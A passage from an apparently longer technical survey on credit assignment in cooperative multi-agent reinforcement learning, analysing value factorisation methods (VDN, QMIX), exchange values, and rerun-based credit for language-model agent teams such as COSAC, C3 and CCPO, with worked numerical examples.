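Here *hᵢ* is what agent *i* has observed and done so far, and *aᵢ* is its next action. Training compares only the sum of the *Qᵢ* with the team's rewards and adjusts all the agents' networks together. After training, each agent can independently choose the action with its highest *Qᵢ*, because these choices together maximise the sum. Sunehag and colleagues do not require *Qᵢ* to be the expected return of any particular reward.

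### Gaps between actions and levels between agents

Suppose a planner writes a short or a long plan, and a coder either tests the program or skips testing. The team's values are

| | Coder tests | Coder skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| Short plan | 8 | 5 |
| Long plan | 6 | 3 |

Individual values of 4 for a short plan, 2 for a long plan, 4 for testing and 1 for skipping reproduce the whole table. So do 104, 102, −96 and −99. In general, adding a constant *cᵢ* to all of each agent *i*'s values leaves every total unchanged if the constants sum to zero. Each agent's highest-valued action also stays the same, so nobody can infer the constants from the team's rewards or behaviour. In a team of *n* agents, *n* − 1 of the constants are free.

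The data determine the gap in credit between an agent's two actions. In every fit, a short plan gets 2 more points than a long one, and testing gets 3 more than skipping. The data therefore show that the planner was right to write a short plan, but not how many of the 8 points the planner earned. Determining each gap also requires varied combinations of actions. If the coder tested after every short plan and never after a long one, only the totals 8 and 3 would appear, and by the row-space rule they would determine only the sum of the two gaps.

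Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, derived the least-squares fit exactly. They assume that the agents chose their actions independently when the data were collected, that every action had some chance of occurring, and that each agent's observation reveals the underlying state *s*. When every agent observes *s* directly, the solution is

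*Qᵢ*(*s*, *aᵢ*) = E[*y* | *s*, *aᵢ*] − ((*n* − 1)/*n*) E[*y* | *s*] + *wᵢ*(*s*)

The target *y* is the reward plus the discounted estimate of future reward. The numbers *wᵢ*(*s*) can take any values that sum to zero over the agents, so they are the free constants again, with a separate set for each state.

If the planner and the coder choose at random, short plans average 6.5 and all runs average 5.5. With *w* set to zero, a short plan therefore gets 6.5 − 2.75 = 3.75. The other values are 1.75 for a long plan, 4.25 for testing and 1.25 for skipping. Rearranging the formula separates what the data determine from what they leave open:

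*Qᵢ* = (E[*y* | *s*, *aᵢ*] − E[*y* | *s*]) + (E[*y* | *s*]/*n* + *wᵢ*)

The left bracket contrasts the action with the agent's average behaviour and equals +1 for a short plan. The right bracket is the agent's share of the team's average. Setting *w* to zero makes these shares equal, but no reward is evidence for that choice over giving the planner the whole average.

Wang and colleagues ignore *w* because it affects neither the choice of actions nor *Q*_tot. They still need the shares to add up to the full total, because Q-learning uses the estimated values as targets for the next round of fitting. If every combination of actions earns 1, their formula gives each agent 1/*n*, whereas a pure contrast gives each agent 0.

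The same feedback can make a wrong additive model unstable. Wang and colleagues prove that, in an example with two agents, two states and two actions, the estimates grow without limit when the data come from uniformly random play and the discount rate is above 0.8. If the data come from agents that nearly always follow their current policy, at least one stable solution leads to the best policy.

### Keeping only the order of the actions

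Choosing good actions doesn't require the team's value to be a sum. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe QMIX, which combines the agents' values with a mixing network. The combination can take any form in which raising one agent's value never lowers the team's:

∂*Q*_tot/∂*Qᵢ* ≥ 0

QMIX keeps the mixing network's weights non-negative, so raising one agent's value never lowers the team's value. When each agent picks the action with its highest value, those actions together form the best joint action.

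Rashid and colleagues illustrate the limits with two small games, in which each of two agents chooses A or B:

| Actions | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both A | 0 | 2 |
| One A, one B | 1 | 1 |
| Both B | 8 | 8 |

In game 1, B is better whatever the partner does. QMIX can give A a value of 0 and B a value of 1, and use the mixing network to map sums of 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 1 and 8. The best additive fit under uniform play gives −1.5, 2.5 and 6.5 instead. In game 2, an agent does better by matching its partner's action. No single ranking of the agent's actions is therefore always right, so QMIX can't represent this game. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also warns that the factorisation QMIX assumes may not be possible in every problem.

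QMIX constrains agents' individual values less than VDN does. In game 1, an agent's values could be 0 and 1,000 instead of 0 and 1, provided the mixing network divides them by 1,000 before combining them. The network can similarly undo any other change that preserves the order of the values. Playing B instead of A adds 1 or 7 points, depending on the partner, but the size of the gap between the agent's two values is arbitrary.

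Wang and colleagues also analyse an even more flexible class, which requires only that the agents' individual best actions together form the best joint action. They prove that fitting this class, which the QPLEX method implements, converges to the optimal team values in their setting. However, an agent's own values then only have to rank its best action highest.

| Factorisation | Permitted team values | What the data can fix for each agent |
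|---|---|---|
| VDN | Sums | Gaps between its actions |
| QMIX | Increasing combinations | Order of its actions |
| Full class | Any | Its best action |

A more flexible factorisation can therefore describe the team better even though its values for individual agents are less meaningful. In Rashid and colleagues' tests using battles in the computer game StarCraft II, QMIX learned faster than VDN and reached better results.

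Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Identity-Aware Learning for Multi-Agent Value Decomposition*, tested whether QMIX needs to distinguish its agents. At every training epoch, they shuffled which agent's value went into which input of the mixing network. On two StarCraft II tasks, the shuffled version played about as well as ordinary QMIX. Good play is therefore weak evidence that a method correctly credits each agent for its contribution.

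Liu and colleagues measure an agent's credit by the derivative ∂*Q*_tot/∂*Qᵢ*. They found that these credits were similar with and without shuffling, and got better results by training the network to give different agents distinguishable credits. But the derivative depends on the scale of the agent's values, which is arbitrary. If the values run from 0 to 1,000 instead of 0 to 1, the derivative is a thousand times smaller for the same team behaviour. Distinguishable credits may help even if they are inaccurate, by encouraging agents to behave differently, as Liu and colleagues intend.

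Some methods divide the reward itself. *TAR²* (Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues, 2025) uses an attention network to split the reward for a whole episode between time steps and then between agents, with positive weights that sum to 1. With 5 agents and 100 steps, it produces 500 credits from one total. Because the weights are positive, an agent that nearly lost a game for its team still gets positive credit if the team wins.

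Weights that sum to 1 don't guarantee that the best policies are preserved, although Kapoor and colleagues present this method as potential shaping that does preserve them. Suppose an agent receives the team's reward plus its own share of that reward, and its actions can affect the share. It would receive more from a team reward of 9 with a 50% share (13.5) than from a team reward of 10 with a 20% share (12), so maximizing its own reward could lower the team's.

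### When the sum finds no credit

Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team scores 1 only if their choices differ. This is the XOR function.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Score | Additive fit, uniform play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Under uniform play, each action has an average score of 0.5, the same as the average over all runs. The additive fit therefore predicts 0.5 every time and shows no difference between each agent's actions. Yet in every row, either agent could change the score by 1 by switching actions. As in the archive example, more runs would not fix this problem.

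The fit also changes with how often the agents choose each action. If agent 1 plays 0 in 90% of runs and agent 2 still plays at random, agent 2's average score is 0.9 when it plays 1 and 0.1 when it plays 0. The fit now gives a gap of 0.8 between agent 2's actions and still gives no gap between agent 1's. If agent 1 mostly played 1 instead, agent 2's gap would reverse. These gaps correctly describe average results with a particular partner, but someone could easily mistake them for facts about the actions themselves.

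### Changing who is on the team

Credit can also go to the agents themselves, as when a company wants to know which of its planners is best. The company can't work this out from team scores if the teams never change. Suppose planner P1 always works with coder C1 and they score 3, while planner P2 always works with coder C2 and they score 9. The difference of 6 could come entirely from the planners, entirely from the coders, or from any mixture of the two.

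If contributions add, one swap is enough to compare the planners. For example, if P1 and C1 score 3 together, P2 and C2 score 9, and P1 and C2 score 4, then C2 contributes 1 more than C1, and P2 contributes 5 more than P1. P2 and C1 should then score 8, so trying that pair tests the additive assumption. But even the scores of all four teams wouldn't determine whether planners contribute more than coders, because raising both planners' credit by 1 and lowering both coders' by 1 leaves every total unchanged. The score of a team of two planners would provide the missing information. If P1 and P2 scored 7 together, the contributions would be 1 and 6 for the planners and 2 and 3 for the coders. However, many workflows can't use a team of two planners, and a planner might not contribute the same amount in a coder's role.

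*Select to Perfect* (Franzmeyer, Elkind and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent's *exchange value* as the expected change in the team's score when the agent replaces a randomly selected other agent. Unlike the Shapley value, it compares only teams of the same size, so it can be used where team size is fixed, as in football. If contributions are additive, it equals the agent's contribution minus the average contribution of the others. In the example it is −2.67 for P1, 4 for P2, −1.33 for C1 and 0 for C2. Exchange values always sum to zero, and when scores exist for teams of every size, they rank agents in the same order as Shapley values.

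Real records contain only some of the possible teams. Franzmeyer and colleagues point out that if two agents appear only once, in the same team, their contributions can't be distinguished, so they give both equal credit. In a dataset that replaces names with a new identifier for every run, this applies to every team, and equal credit is therefore a convention.

They measured the problem in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, and in a simulation of agents using up a shared resource. They calculated accurate exchange values from data on every possible team, then removed teams to see how the estimates changed. The average error rose as the share of observed teams fell, and it was largest for anonymised data. To reduce the error, they used records of each agent's behaviour to group similar agents in many ways, chose the grouping that made the exchange values vary most, and treated each group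 as one agent. This reduced the error substantially. The method adds information that the scores lack, but it assumes that agents who behave alike contribute alike.

Franzmeyer and colleagues then trained agents to imitate only the demonstrators with high exchange values. They compared this with imitating everyone and with imitating every member of the highest-scoring teams. The table gives the trained team's average score.

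| Data | Everyone | High-scoring teams | High exchange values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked, small room, 25% saboteurs | 40.8 | 64.8 | 104.2 |
| Overcooked, ring-shaped kitchen, 25% saboteurs | 10.4 | 14.6 | 12.4 |
| Overcooked, small room, anonymised human players | 153.3 | 163.3 | 170.9 |
| StarCraft II, one of three tasks | 12.1 | 15.4 | 17.4 |

Individual credit usually helped because a successful team can include a bad member, and choosing whole teams to imitate would mean imitating that member too. The results for human players can't show that the credits were right, since nobody knows how much each player actually contributed.

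### COSAC and teams of language models

Language-model agents often work in a fixed order, each reading what the earlier ones wrote. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) fits an additive model to such a team's rewards. It uses a one-hot encoding, which has a column for each action available to each agent, with a 1 if the agent took that action and a 0 otherwise. For three agents with two actions each, the choices (α, β, α) become (1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0). It then estimates each action's contribution by ridge regression, as Efroni and colleagues did with visit counts.

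Every agent takes exactly one action in every run, so its columns always sum to 1. With *K* agents, this leaves *K* − 1 directions that the rewards can't determine, the same constants as in VDN. The ridge penalty sets their values.

COSAC then avoids using those values. It credits an agent with the team reward the model predicts after the agent's action, minus the reward it predicts when the agent chooses again according to its policy. The subtraction cancels the constants. The credit includes both the direct effect of the agent's own action and the indirect effect of its influence on later agents.

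Suppose the planner chooses short and long plans equally often, and the coder tests 80% of the time after a short plan but only 50% after a long one. A short plan is worth 2 more than a long one, and the planner already chooses short plans half the time, so the direct effect of a short plan is 2 × 0.5 = 1. A short plan also raises the chance of testing from the average 65% to 80%, and testing is worth 3 more than skipping, so the indirect effect is 3 × 0.15 = 0.45 and the total credit is 1.45. COSAC estimates the indirect effect by having the later agents generate new continuations and scoring them with the fitted model, which takes computation but no new rewards.

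When agents' actions interact, the regression estimates the best additive approximation to the reward under the policy that collected the data. Deshmukh and colleagues bound the resulting error in an agent's credit by two terms. One measures how much the model's error changes when the agent's action changes. The other is the model's largest error multiplied by how strongly the action shifts what later agents do. Both are zero if the fitted model is exact.

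They first tested COSAC on an artificial task with known rewards and four actions per agent, which let them calculate the correct credits. With 16 agents and batches of 16 runs, COSAC's mean squared error was about half that of C3, which reruns the later agents to get real rewards. COSAC's error was also about one-thirtieth of the error from giving every agent the same credit.

Part of the thirtyfold gain is easy to achieve. If 16 agents act independently and their contributions vary equally, shared credit adds the variation of 15 teammates to each agent's credit, so its squared error is about 15 times that of giving every agent zero credit. The 16 rewards also can't determine the 49 independent quantities in the additive model, so much of the estimate depends on the ridge penalty.

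Better credit also improved learning, but only in larger teams. The table shows average regret across tasks with different degrees of interaction. Regret measures how far rewards during training fell short of the best possible.

| Agents | Shared credit | C3 | COSAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.116 | 0.244 | 0.125 |
| 6 | 0.119 | 0.263 | 0.107 |
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.273 | 0.102 |

All methods had the same budget of real rewards. C3 spent much of it on reruns and therefore made fewer updates.

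Deshmukh and colleagues also built a two-agent XOR game, in which each agent has four numbered actions and the reward depends on whether the sum of the two chosen numbers is even or odd. They compared the additive model with one that adds a column for each pair of actions.

| True reward | Columns | Error in second agent's credit | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Separate actions | 0.026 | 0.160 |
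| Additive | Also pairs | 0.099 | 0.183 |
| XOR | Separate actions | 1.742 | 0.144 |
| XOR | Also pairs | 0.643 | 0.084 |

Shared credit had a regret of 0.104 on the XOR reward. Dividing credit with the wrong model was therefore worse than not dividing it. The pair columns removed most of the error on XOR but made the estimates noisier when the reward was additive.

The experiments with language models were small. In one, four agents with 600 million parameters each answered ten science questions from a test called ARC, with a separate training run for each question. When the reward required the agents to agree on the right answer, the average reward over training was 0.721 with COSAC and 0.663 with shared credit. When the reward was the fraction of agents with the right answer, COSAC averaged 0.757 and shared credit 0.738, although shared credit ended slightly higher, at 0.922 against 0.903.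 COSAC's average lead was smallest with this second reward, even though the fraction is exactly a sum of individual contributions, as its additive model assumes.

In one run, four agents answered a multiple-choice question about which material would spread out to fill a larger container. They chose air, water, water and air. Shared credit gave each agent −0.016. COSAC gave them +0.040, −0.109, −0.109 and +0.138, so only the two agents that correctly chose air got positive credit. The first agent got positive credit even though it had written that only a solid expands to fill space, because COSAC treats all answers with the same letter as the same action. A grader could also have marked the four answers separately, so this task did not really need an estimate from the team's reward.

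In the other experiment, a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finalizer worked on ten programming tasks from the MBPP set. Only the final program was scored, by the fraction of tests it passed. Free text has no fixed list of actions, so Deshmukh and colleagues sorted each agent's outputs into four to eight bins by similarity of meaning. They also included columns for pairs of bins. If all four agents have eight bins, the model has 416 columns, but one training run produces only 360 scored programs, so at least 56 directions remain undetermined. Calculating the credits also requires assuming that all texts in a bin contribute equally.

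The average reward over training was 0.948 with COSAC and 0.867 with shared credit, so COSAC had 61% less regret. A single task, converting degrees to radians, accounted for 81% of the gain. On the other nine tasks, COSAC reduced regret by 24% and did better on three, the same on two and worse on four. COSAC also used four times the learning rate, to compensate for its smaller credits, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dividing credit.

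### Estimating what a different action would have earned

Difference rewards replace the question of shares with a contrast. Agent *i*'s reward is

*Dᵢ* = *r*(*s*, *a*) − *r*(*s*, *a* with *aᵢ* replaced by a default action)

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) note in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* that this usually requires a simulator and a separate simulation for each agent. Someone must also choose the default action, and the choice affects the result, as with the idle worker and the saboteur.

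Their method, COMA, trains a critic to predict the team's return from the state and all the agents' actions. It compares the actual joint action with the average over what agent *i* might have done instead:

*Aᵢ* = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − Σ_*b* πᵢ(*b*) *Q*(*s*, *a* with *aᵢ* replaced by *b*)

Subtracting an average weighted by the policy's own probabilities avoids the need for a default action. Like a shaping potential, this average drops out of the expected policy gradient, but subtracting it reduces noise from the other agents' choices.

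In the XOR example with uniform play, the additive fit assigns no credit, but an accurate critic gives both agents +0.5 when the team scores and −0.5 when it doesn't. These credits average to zero for each action because the partner is equally likely to choose the same action or the other one. The expected update is therefore zero until one agent happens to favour an action, after which the other can learn to do the opposite.

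The critic learns from the same team rewards as every other method here. If the coder has always tested after a short plan, the data contain no run where it skipped testing after one. The critic will still predict a return for that combination, but the prediction depends on how the network generalises.

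## Replacing one part and running again

If the team can go back to the moment after the short plan, it can make the coder skip testing, let the run finish and record the score. It then doesn't have to rely on a critic's prediction of that score.

### What a rerun estimates

Zhang writes the contrast for a unit *u*, which may be a token, a reasoning step, a tool call or a message, as

Δᵤ(*q*; ρ) = E[*R*(run with *a*) − *R*(run with *a*′)]

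The recorded run contained *a*, and the replacement *a*′ comes from a stated distribution *q*. Both runs start from the same state *z*, which includes everything before the unit that can affect what follows. The protocol ρ specifies which policy continues the run, when the run stops, how it is scored and where its random numbers come from. If *q* is the policy's own distribution over next actions and the same policy continues the run, the contrast is the advantage.

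Suppose an experimenter restores *z* before trying each of two actions. Both actions must be possible at *z* and mean the same thing in either run, and both runs must follow ρ. Zhang shows that the average difference in score is then an unbiased estimate of the contrast. Each rerun is drawn from the distribution that the definition averages over, so each difference has the contrast as its expected value, and so does the average of the differences.

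The two runs may share random numbers, because the expected difference between their scores doesn't depend on how the scores are correlated. Sharing can reduce the noise in that difference. If each score has a variance of 0.25, the difference has a variance of 0.5 when the runs are independent and 0.1 when the scores have a correlation of 0.8.

Estimating an action's effect from old logs requires stronger assumptions than replacing the action and running again. Among runs with the same recorded state, the choice between the two actions must be unrelated to the scores that either would have received, and both actions must sometimes occur.

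### Opposite credit from the same log

Zhang shows what can go wrong when the log omits part of the state. In a concrete version of the counterexample, an agent must send a file through server 1 or server 2. The log omits a note in the agent's memory that names each server half the time. The agent always uses the server named in the note, and every run scores 1.

| Server in the note | Server used | Score | Other server's score, world 1 | Other server's score, world 2 |
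|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In world 1, server 1 would always work and server 2 would work half the time, so choosing server 1 has a contrast of +½. In world 2, the servers' roles are reversed and the contrast is −½. Both worlds produce the same text, actions and scores, so even the sign of the credit can't be determined from a log of any length. A single rerun can determine it. If the note is restored to "server 1" and the agent is forced to use server 2, the run fails in world 1 and succeeds in world 2.

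### Continuing a half-written solution

For a single model working on a mathematics problem, the text so far seems to be the whole state, so a rerun is easy. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, fed a partial solution back to the model, sampled *K* continuations and averaged their rewards:

*V̂*(*s*) = (1/*K*) Σₖ *R*(continuation *k*)

The credit for a reasoning step is the value after it minus the value before it, and every token in the step gets this credit. The continuations used to estimate these values are similar to those used to create Monte Carlo labels for process reward models, but here the current policy generates them and they are used directly to update it.

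The method replaced PPO's critic, which Kazemnejad and colleagues found barely better than chance at ranking alternative next steps. Of the methods they compared, it reached the best accuracy, and did so in as little as a third of the time, although each update took longer. They also found that most steps hardly changed the chance of success.

Individual credits are noisy when *K*, the number of continuations from each point, is small. If a solution succeeds half the time and *K* is 8, each estimated value has a standard error of 0.18, and the difference between two has a standard error of 0.25. Reducing the error in the difference to 0.05, enough to notice a step that adds 0.1 to the chance of success, would take 200 continuations from each point. Training can use far fewer because the estimate is unbiased for any *K*, so the errors average out over many updates.

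*InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) replaces a mistaken step with a specific correction instead of another sample from the policy. The model compares its failed solution with a reference solution, finds the first mistake and writes one step to replace it. Yang and colleagues tested this on 334 competition problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed 128 times each.

| The model continues from | Successful continuations | Problems solved at least once |
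|---|---|---|
| Steps before the mistake, plus the mistake | 0.0713% | 29 |
| Steps before the mistake only | 0.0726% | 31 |
| Steps before the mistake, plus a correction written without the reference | 0.171% | 47 |
| Steps before the mistake, plus a correction written with the reference | 1.56% | 80 |

The top two rows show that the mistake lowers the success rate by almost nothing compared with what the policy would otherwise write, because the policy nearly always fails from there anyway. A method like VinePPO would therefore assign the step almost no blame. Compared with the informed correction, the mistake lowers the success rate by about 1.5 percentage points, but that difference also includes the value of knowledge from the reference solution, so it doesn't measure the mistake alone.

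Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the correct opening steps and the correction, without the continuation, and followed this with ordinary reinforcement learning. The resulting model scored 25.6% on 40 problems from IMO-AnswerBench, an olympiad-level test, compared with 23.5% for reinforcement learning alone and 11.7% for the original model. Fine-tuning on the reference solutions instead, followed by the same reinforcement learning, gave 11.6%. The corrections may have helped partly because they left most of the text in the model's own style, so this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of locating the mistake.

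### Re-feeding text and restoring the state

Zhang distinguishes re-feeding text from resuming a model's exact internal state, and both from restoring the outside environment. Feeding a transcript back to an agent does not undo an email it has sent. Even without an outside environment, re-feeding the text can put the model in a slightly different state. As a model writes, it caches intermediate numbers for the earlier tokens. Recomputing them from the text can change the order of the additions, which changes the rounding and slightly shifts the next-token probabilities. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one is chosen, and with it the rest of the answer.

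In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, Matteson (2026) measured how token credit changes when continuations start from re-fed text instead of the cached state. The test covered tokens where the model's top two candidates differed in probability by a factor of less than 2.7. A token's credit was the success rate of continuations after it minus the success rate after the best alternative. Matteson estimated each credit three times with the same random seeds, twice from the cached state and once from re-fed text.

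In the main experiment, with four continuations per option, 636 tokens had nonzero credit in at least one pass. The two cached passes disagreed on whether the credit was positive, negative or zero for 15.1% of these tokens. Re-feeding the text gave a different result from the first cached pass for 33.8%. Most of these changes were to or from zero, and only 3.9% of the tokens switched between positive and negative credit. Across six configurations, re-feeding added 14 to 28 percentage points of disagreement.

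The average shift was −0.011, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so methods that average over many tokens should be largely safe. Selecting important tokens is less safe. When Matteson kept only tokens with a credit of at least 0.5 in either direction, the re-fed and cached selections overlapped by 0.68 (tokens in both divided by tokens in either), compared with 0.84 between the two cached selections.

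Some of this disagreement is sampling error, which the shared seeds would have hidden if the replays had been exact. With 16 continuations, the overlap between the re-fed and cached selections rose to 0.90. But re-feeding also changed many credits when the model always took its most likely next token, so near-ties matter even without sampling. With software that keeps the order of the arithmetic fixed, all three passes agreed on all 395 tokens tested.

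### C3 and teams that communicate through text

A team of language models can satisfy the conditions for an unbiased rerun if its agents communicate only through recorded text. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) bases its method, C3, on this case. The recorded text, or trace, is the state at a decision point if inserting a message after restoring only the text gives the same distribution of later messages and rewards as inserting it after restoring everything.

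The requirement covers tool results, memory and the choice of who acts next. If a component is truly random, C3 can resample it from its distribution given the recorded text. This adds noise but no bias. If an unrecorded database affects what happens next, the guarantee fails, as it did with the missing note.

At each decision point, C3 samples *n* alternative messages from a frozen copy of the current policy. For each alternative, it resets the team to the recorded text, inserts the alternative and lets the later agents finish. The average reward over *c* such continuations is the alternative's estimated value. Its credit is this value minus the average value of the other alternatives.

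Suppose four plans are each continued four times, leading to 3, 2, 2 and 1 successes. The best plan has a value of 0.75, and the other three average 0.417. Subtracting that average as a baseline gives the best plan a credit of 0.333. The middle plans get 0 and the worst gets −0.333. If each plan's baseline also included its own value, the best would get only 0.25.

Leaving the plan out of its own baseline makes the credit unbiased. The other plans are independent samples from the same policy, so their expected value is the policy's average at that point. Subtracting that average from the plan's expected value gives the plan's advantage. The proof also requires that the continuations be independent and that their numbers be chosen in advance. Stopping early on a plan that looks good could introduce bias.

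Let σ² be the variance of the reward once the message is fixed, and let *B* = *nc* be the number of continuations at the decision point. One plan's average has variance σ²/*c*, and the average for the other *n* − 1 plans has variance σ²/((*n* − 1)*c*). The variances add, and substituting *c* = *B*/*n* gives

Var(*Â*) = σ²*n*² / (*B*(*n* − 1))

For four plans, 16 continuations and σ² = 0.25 (the largest possible variance for a pass/fail reward), the variance of the credit estimate is 0.083. Its standard deviation is 0.29, almost as large as the best plan's credit of 0.333. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 would take about 133 continuations.

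The formula for predicting noise doesn't include the number of agents. Chen and colleagues measured noise between 0.90 and 1.07 times the prediction in six workflows with 2 to 10 decision points. But a larger team must divide a fixed budget among more decisions. Eight continuations spread evenly over five decision points average fewer than two per point, so some points have only one continuation and nothing to compare it with.

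### When there is little to rank

An unbiased credit can still be useless for choosing between messages if the messages hardly differ in value. Chen and colleagues examined four alternatives for the opening message in each workflow, using four continuations of each. They split the continuations in half and compared the rankings of the alternatives from the two halves.

| Workflow | Decision points | Variance of the true values | Noise variance of a four-run average | Rank correlation between halves |
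|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents in a chain | 2 | 0.077 | 0.023 | 0.64 |
| Two agents alternating twice | 4 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.46 |
| Planner, two parallel solvers, integrator | 4 | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.28 |
| Three agents in a chain | 3 | 0.014 | 0.038 | 0.16 |
| Five agents in a chain | 5 | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.15 |
| Ten agents in a chain | 10 | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.01 |

The noise roughly doubles from the shortest chain to the longest, while the variance of the true values falls by a factor of about 25. In the ten-agent chain, the opening agent only restates the problem, and one restatement is about as good as another. Based on the variances in the table, two rankings of these restatements would each need roughly 110 continuations per alternative to agree as well as the halves in the two-agent chain did with two per alternative. The correlations between halves exclude decisions where either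 half gave all alternatives the same score.

Chen and colleagues also compared C3 with a critic on the two-agent chain. They held out 100 decision points and built a reference ranking from 16 fresh continuations of each alternative. C3's ranking from four continuations correlated at 0.69 with the reference, while the critic's correlated at 0.29. A ranking from a second set of 16 continuations correlated at only 0.73, so C3 was close to the limit set by noise in the reference.

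The critic was trained on 400 other decision points and used no continuations at the test points, whereas C3 used 16 at each. The critic was also a small text encoder, so a larger one might do better. Training on four times as many rollouts did not close the gap.

### Training with the executed contrasts

Chen and colleagues trained a Reasoner, which writes a plan, and an Actor, which writes the solution. In the COSAC experiments, C3 had done worse than shared credit because its reruns used up the reward budget. With the Reasoner and Actor, C3 reused the same runs for both agents. Two plans with four solutions each provide eight rewards, which C3 uses to compare the two plans and to compare the solutions within each plan. The agents write 10 messages, instead of the 16 in eight separate runs.

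With a limit of 512 tokens per message, C3 scored 82.8% on the MATH500 test, averaged over five training runs. MAGRPO, which gives both agents one score for the whole run, reached 74.5%, and MAPPO, which uses a critic, reached 69.3%. C3 and MAGRPO did not differ significantly on the other three tests, two of which were already nearly solved.

C3's lead was much smaller when messages could contain up to 2,048 tokens. C3 averaged 65.3% on four tests, compared with 64.2% for MAPPO and 63.0% for the untrained team. Each method had only one training run. The untrained team already scored 88.5% on MATH500 under this limit, so part of the large gain in the 512-token setting may have come from learning to finish within that limit. C3 did use 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO.

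All the tests used mathematics problems with checkable answers, and the prompts contained only the question, fixed instructions and earlier messages. Chen and colleagues trained only teams of two and three agents. For longer chains, they measured how noisy the credits were but did not test whether training on them works. Rerunning agents that change files or websites would also require a way to undo those changes.

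### Deleting an agent

Removing an agent and seeing how the rest of the team performs takes less computation, but it estimates the value of having the agent there. Suppose the four plans from earlier have true success rates of 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, the planner's average is 0.5, and the Actor's success rate without a plan is 0.7.

| Plan's success rate | Contrast with an average plan | Contrast with no plan |
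|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.45 |

Deletion lowers every credit by 0.2. The plans keep their order, but the two middle plans now look harmful even though they are typical of the planner. A manager deciding whether to employ the planner needs the right-hand column, as with the redundant archive workers. That column would mislead someone comparing a typical plan with a typical solution, because each agent's credits have their own offset.

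Chen and colleagues prove that more runs can't remove this offset. Deleting the planner's message gives later agents an input that the planner would almost never produce. If the message normally appears word for word in what a later agent reads, deleting it shifts the distribution of that agent's input by a total variation distance of at least 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the planner writes an empty message. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The offset is at most this distance times the range of expected rewards across the possible inputs, so it can be zero if the change doesn't affect the expected reward.

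The offset for the first agent in the three-agent chain was estimated on 150 questions. In 52 of them, the alternatives differed in estimated value and strongly influenced the answer. The offset across those 52 questions averaged only 0.02 because positive and negative values mostly cancelled, but its average absolute value was 0.20. Some of that 0.20 is sampling noise, since the estimate with the agent present came from 16 runs per question.

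### CCPO's answer without the Thinker

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses deletion in training. In its method, CCPO, a Thinker writes reasoning for a Solver. For each joint attempt, the Solver also answers alone, and the Thinker's credit is the joint reward minus the solo reward. This takes one extra answer per attempt, whereas C3 needs several continuations for each message.

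Subtracting the solo answer's reward does not bias the Thinker's training. The solo answer doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote, so that reward drops out of the expected policy gradient, like a shaping potential. Li and colleagues prove this and give a condition under which the subtraction reduces noise.

However, their condition compares CCPO with a shared reward that has nothing subtracted from it, whereas GRPO already subtracts the group's average. Subtracting the reward of a separate solo answer from each attempt can then add noise. If the team and the Solver alone each succeed half the time, half of the variance in the Thinker's raw credit comes from solo answers that its message could not affect. Subtracting the average solo reward for a problem would avoid this noise, but it would cancel when GRPO compared the attempts, because every attempt would have the same amount subtracted.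 Averaged over enough attempts, the shared reward also gives no net push to a Thinker whose reasoning makes no difference.

CCPO cannot compute the same contrast for the Solver, because the team has no answer without it. CCPO gives the Solver a weighted mixture of the joint and solo scores, with more weight on the joint score if the Thinker has usually helped.

With the GRPO optimiser, CCPO raised MATH500 accuracy by 1.0 to 2.2 points over shared rewards on four models. On AMC23, the change ranged from a gain of 15 points to a loss of 12.5. With GSPO, one model's MATH500 score fell from 87.0% to 84.4%. These are single training runs, so the small differences mean little. The trained Solvers used the Thinker's messages, since removing them lowered MATH500 accuracy by 1.4 to 4.6 points on the three models tested.

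### Choices the policy never makes

Suppose an orchestrator creates a subagent for every hard task and for no easy one. It succeeds on 60% of the hard tasks and 90% of the easy ones. Because the tasks differ in difficulty, the 30-point gap doesn't show that subagents are harmful. The success rate on the hard tasks without a subagent could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the subagent's effect on those tasks could range from +60 to −40 points.

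*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* notes informally that the effect of creating a subagent at a given point is not identifiable from the policy's own runs unless those runs include both creating and not creating one there, or someone adds structural assumptions. An additive model like COSAC's could supply a number, but it would depend on the assumption of additivity.

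C3's sampling would not solve this either, because it draws its alternatives from the same policy. If the orchestrator creates a subagent 99.9% of the time at some point in a run, four sampled alternatives will all create one 99.6% of the time. To test the other choice, an experimenter has to restore the run to that point and force the orchestrator not to create a subagent.

Even then, the result depends on how the rest of the system acts after the replacement. An orchestrator that has always delegated hard tasks may be bad at doing them alone, and a rerun without the subagent will reflect that inexperience. Comparing the two runs correctly shows what the subagent adds for the current orchestrator, but it may overstate what the subagent would add once the orchestrator had practised working alone.

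### Why contrasts are not shares

Some contrasts do have a fixed sum. If the messages are the only source of randomness, the advantages under one policy add up along a run to that run's reward minus the expected reward.

With other replacements, the contrasts do not even add up to the reward. For the two workers who each held half of a password, they added up to twice the reward.

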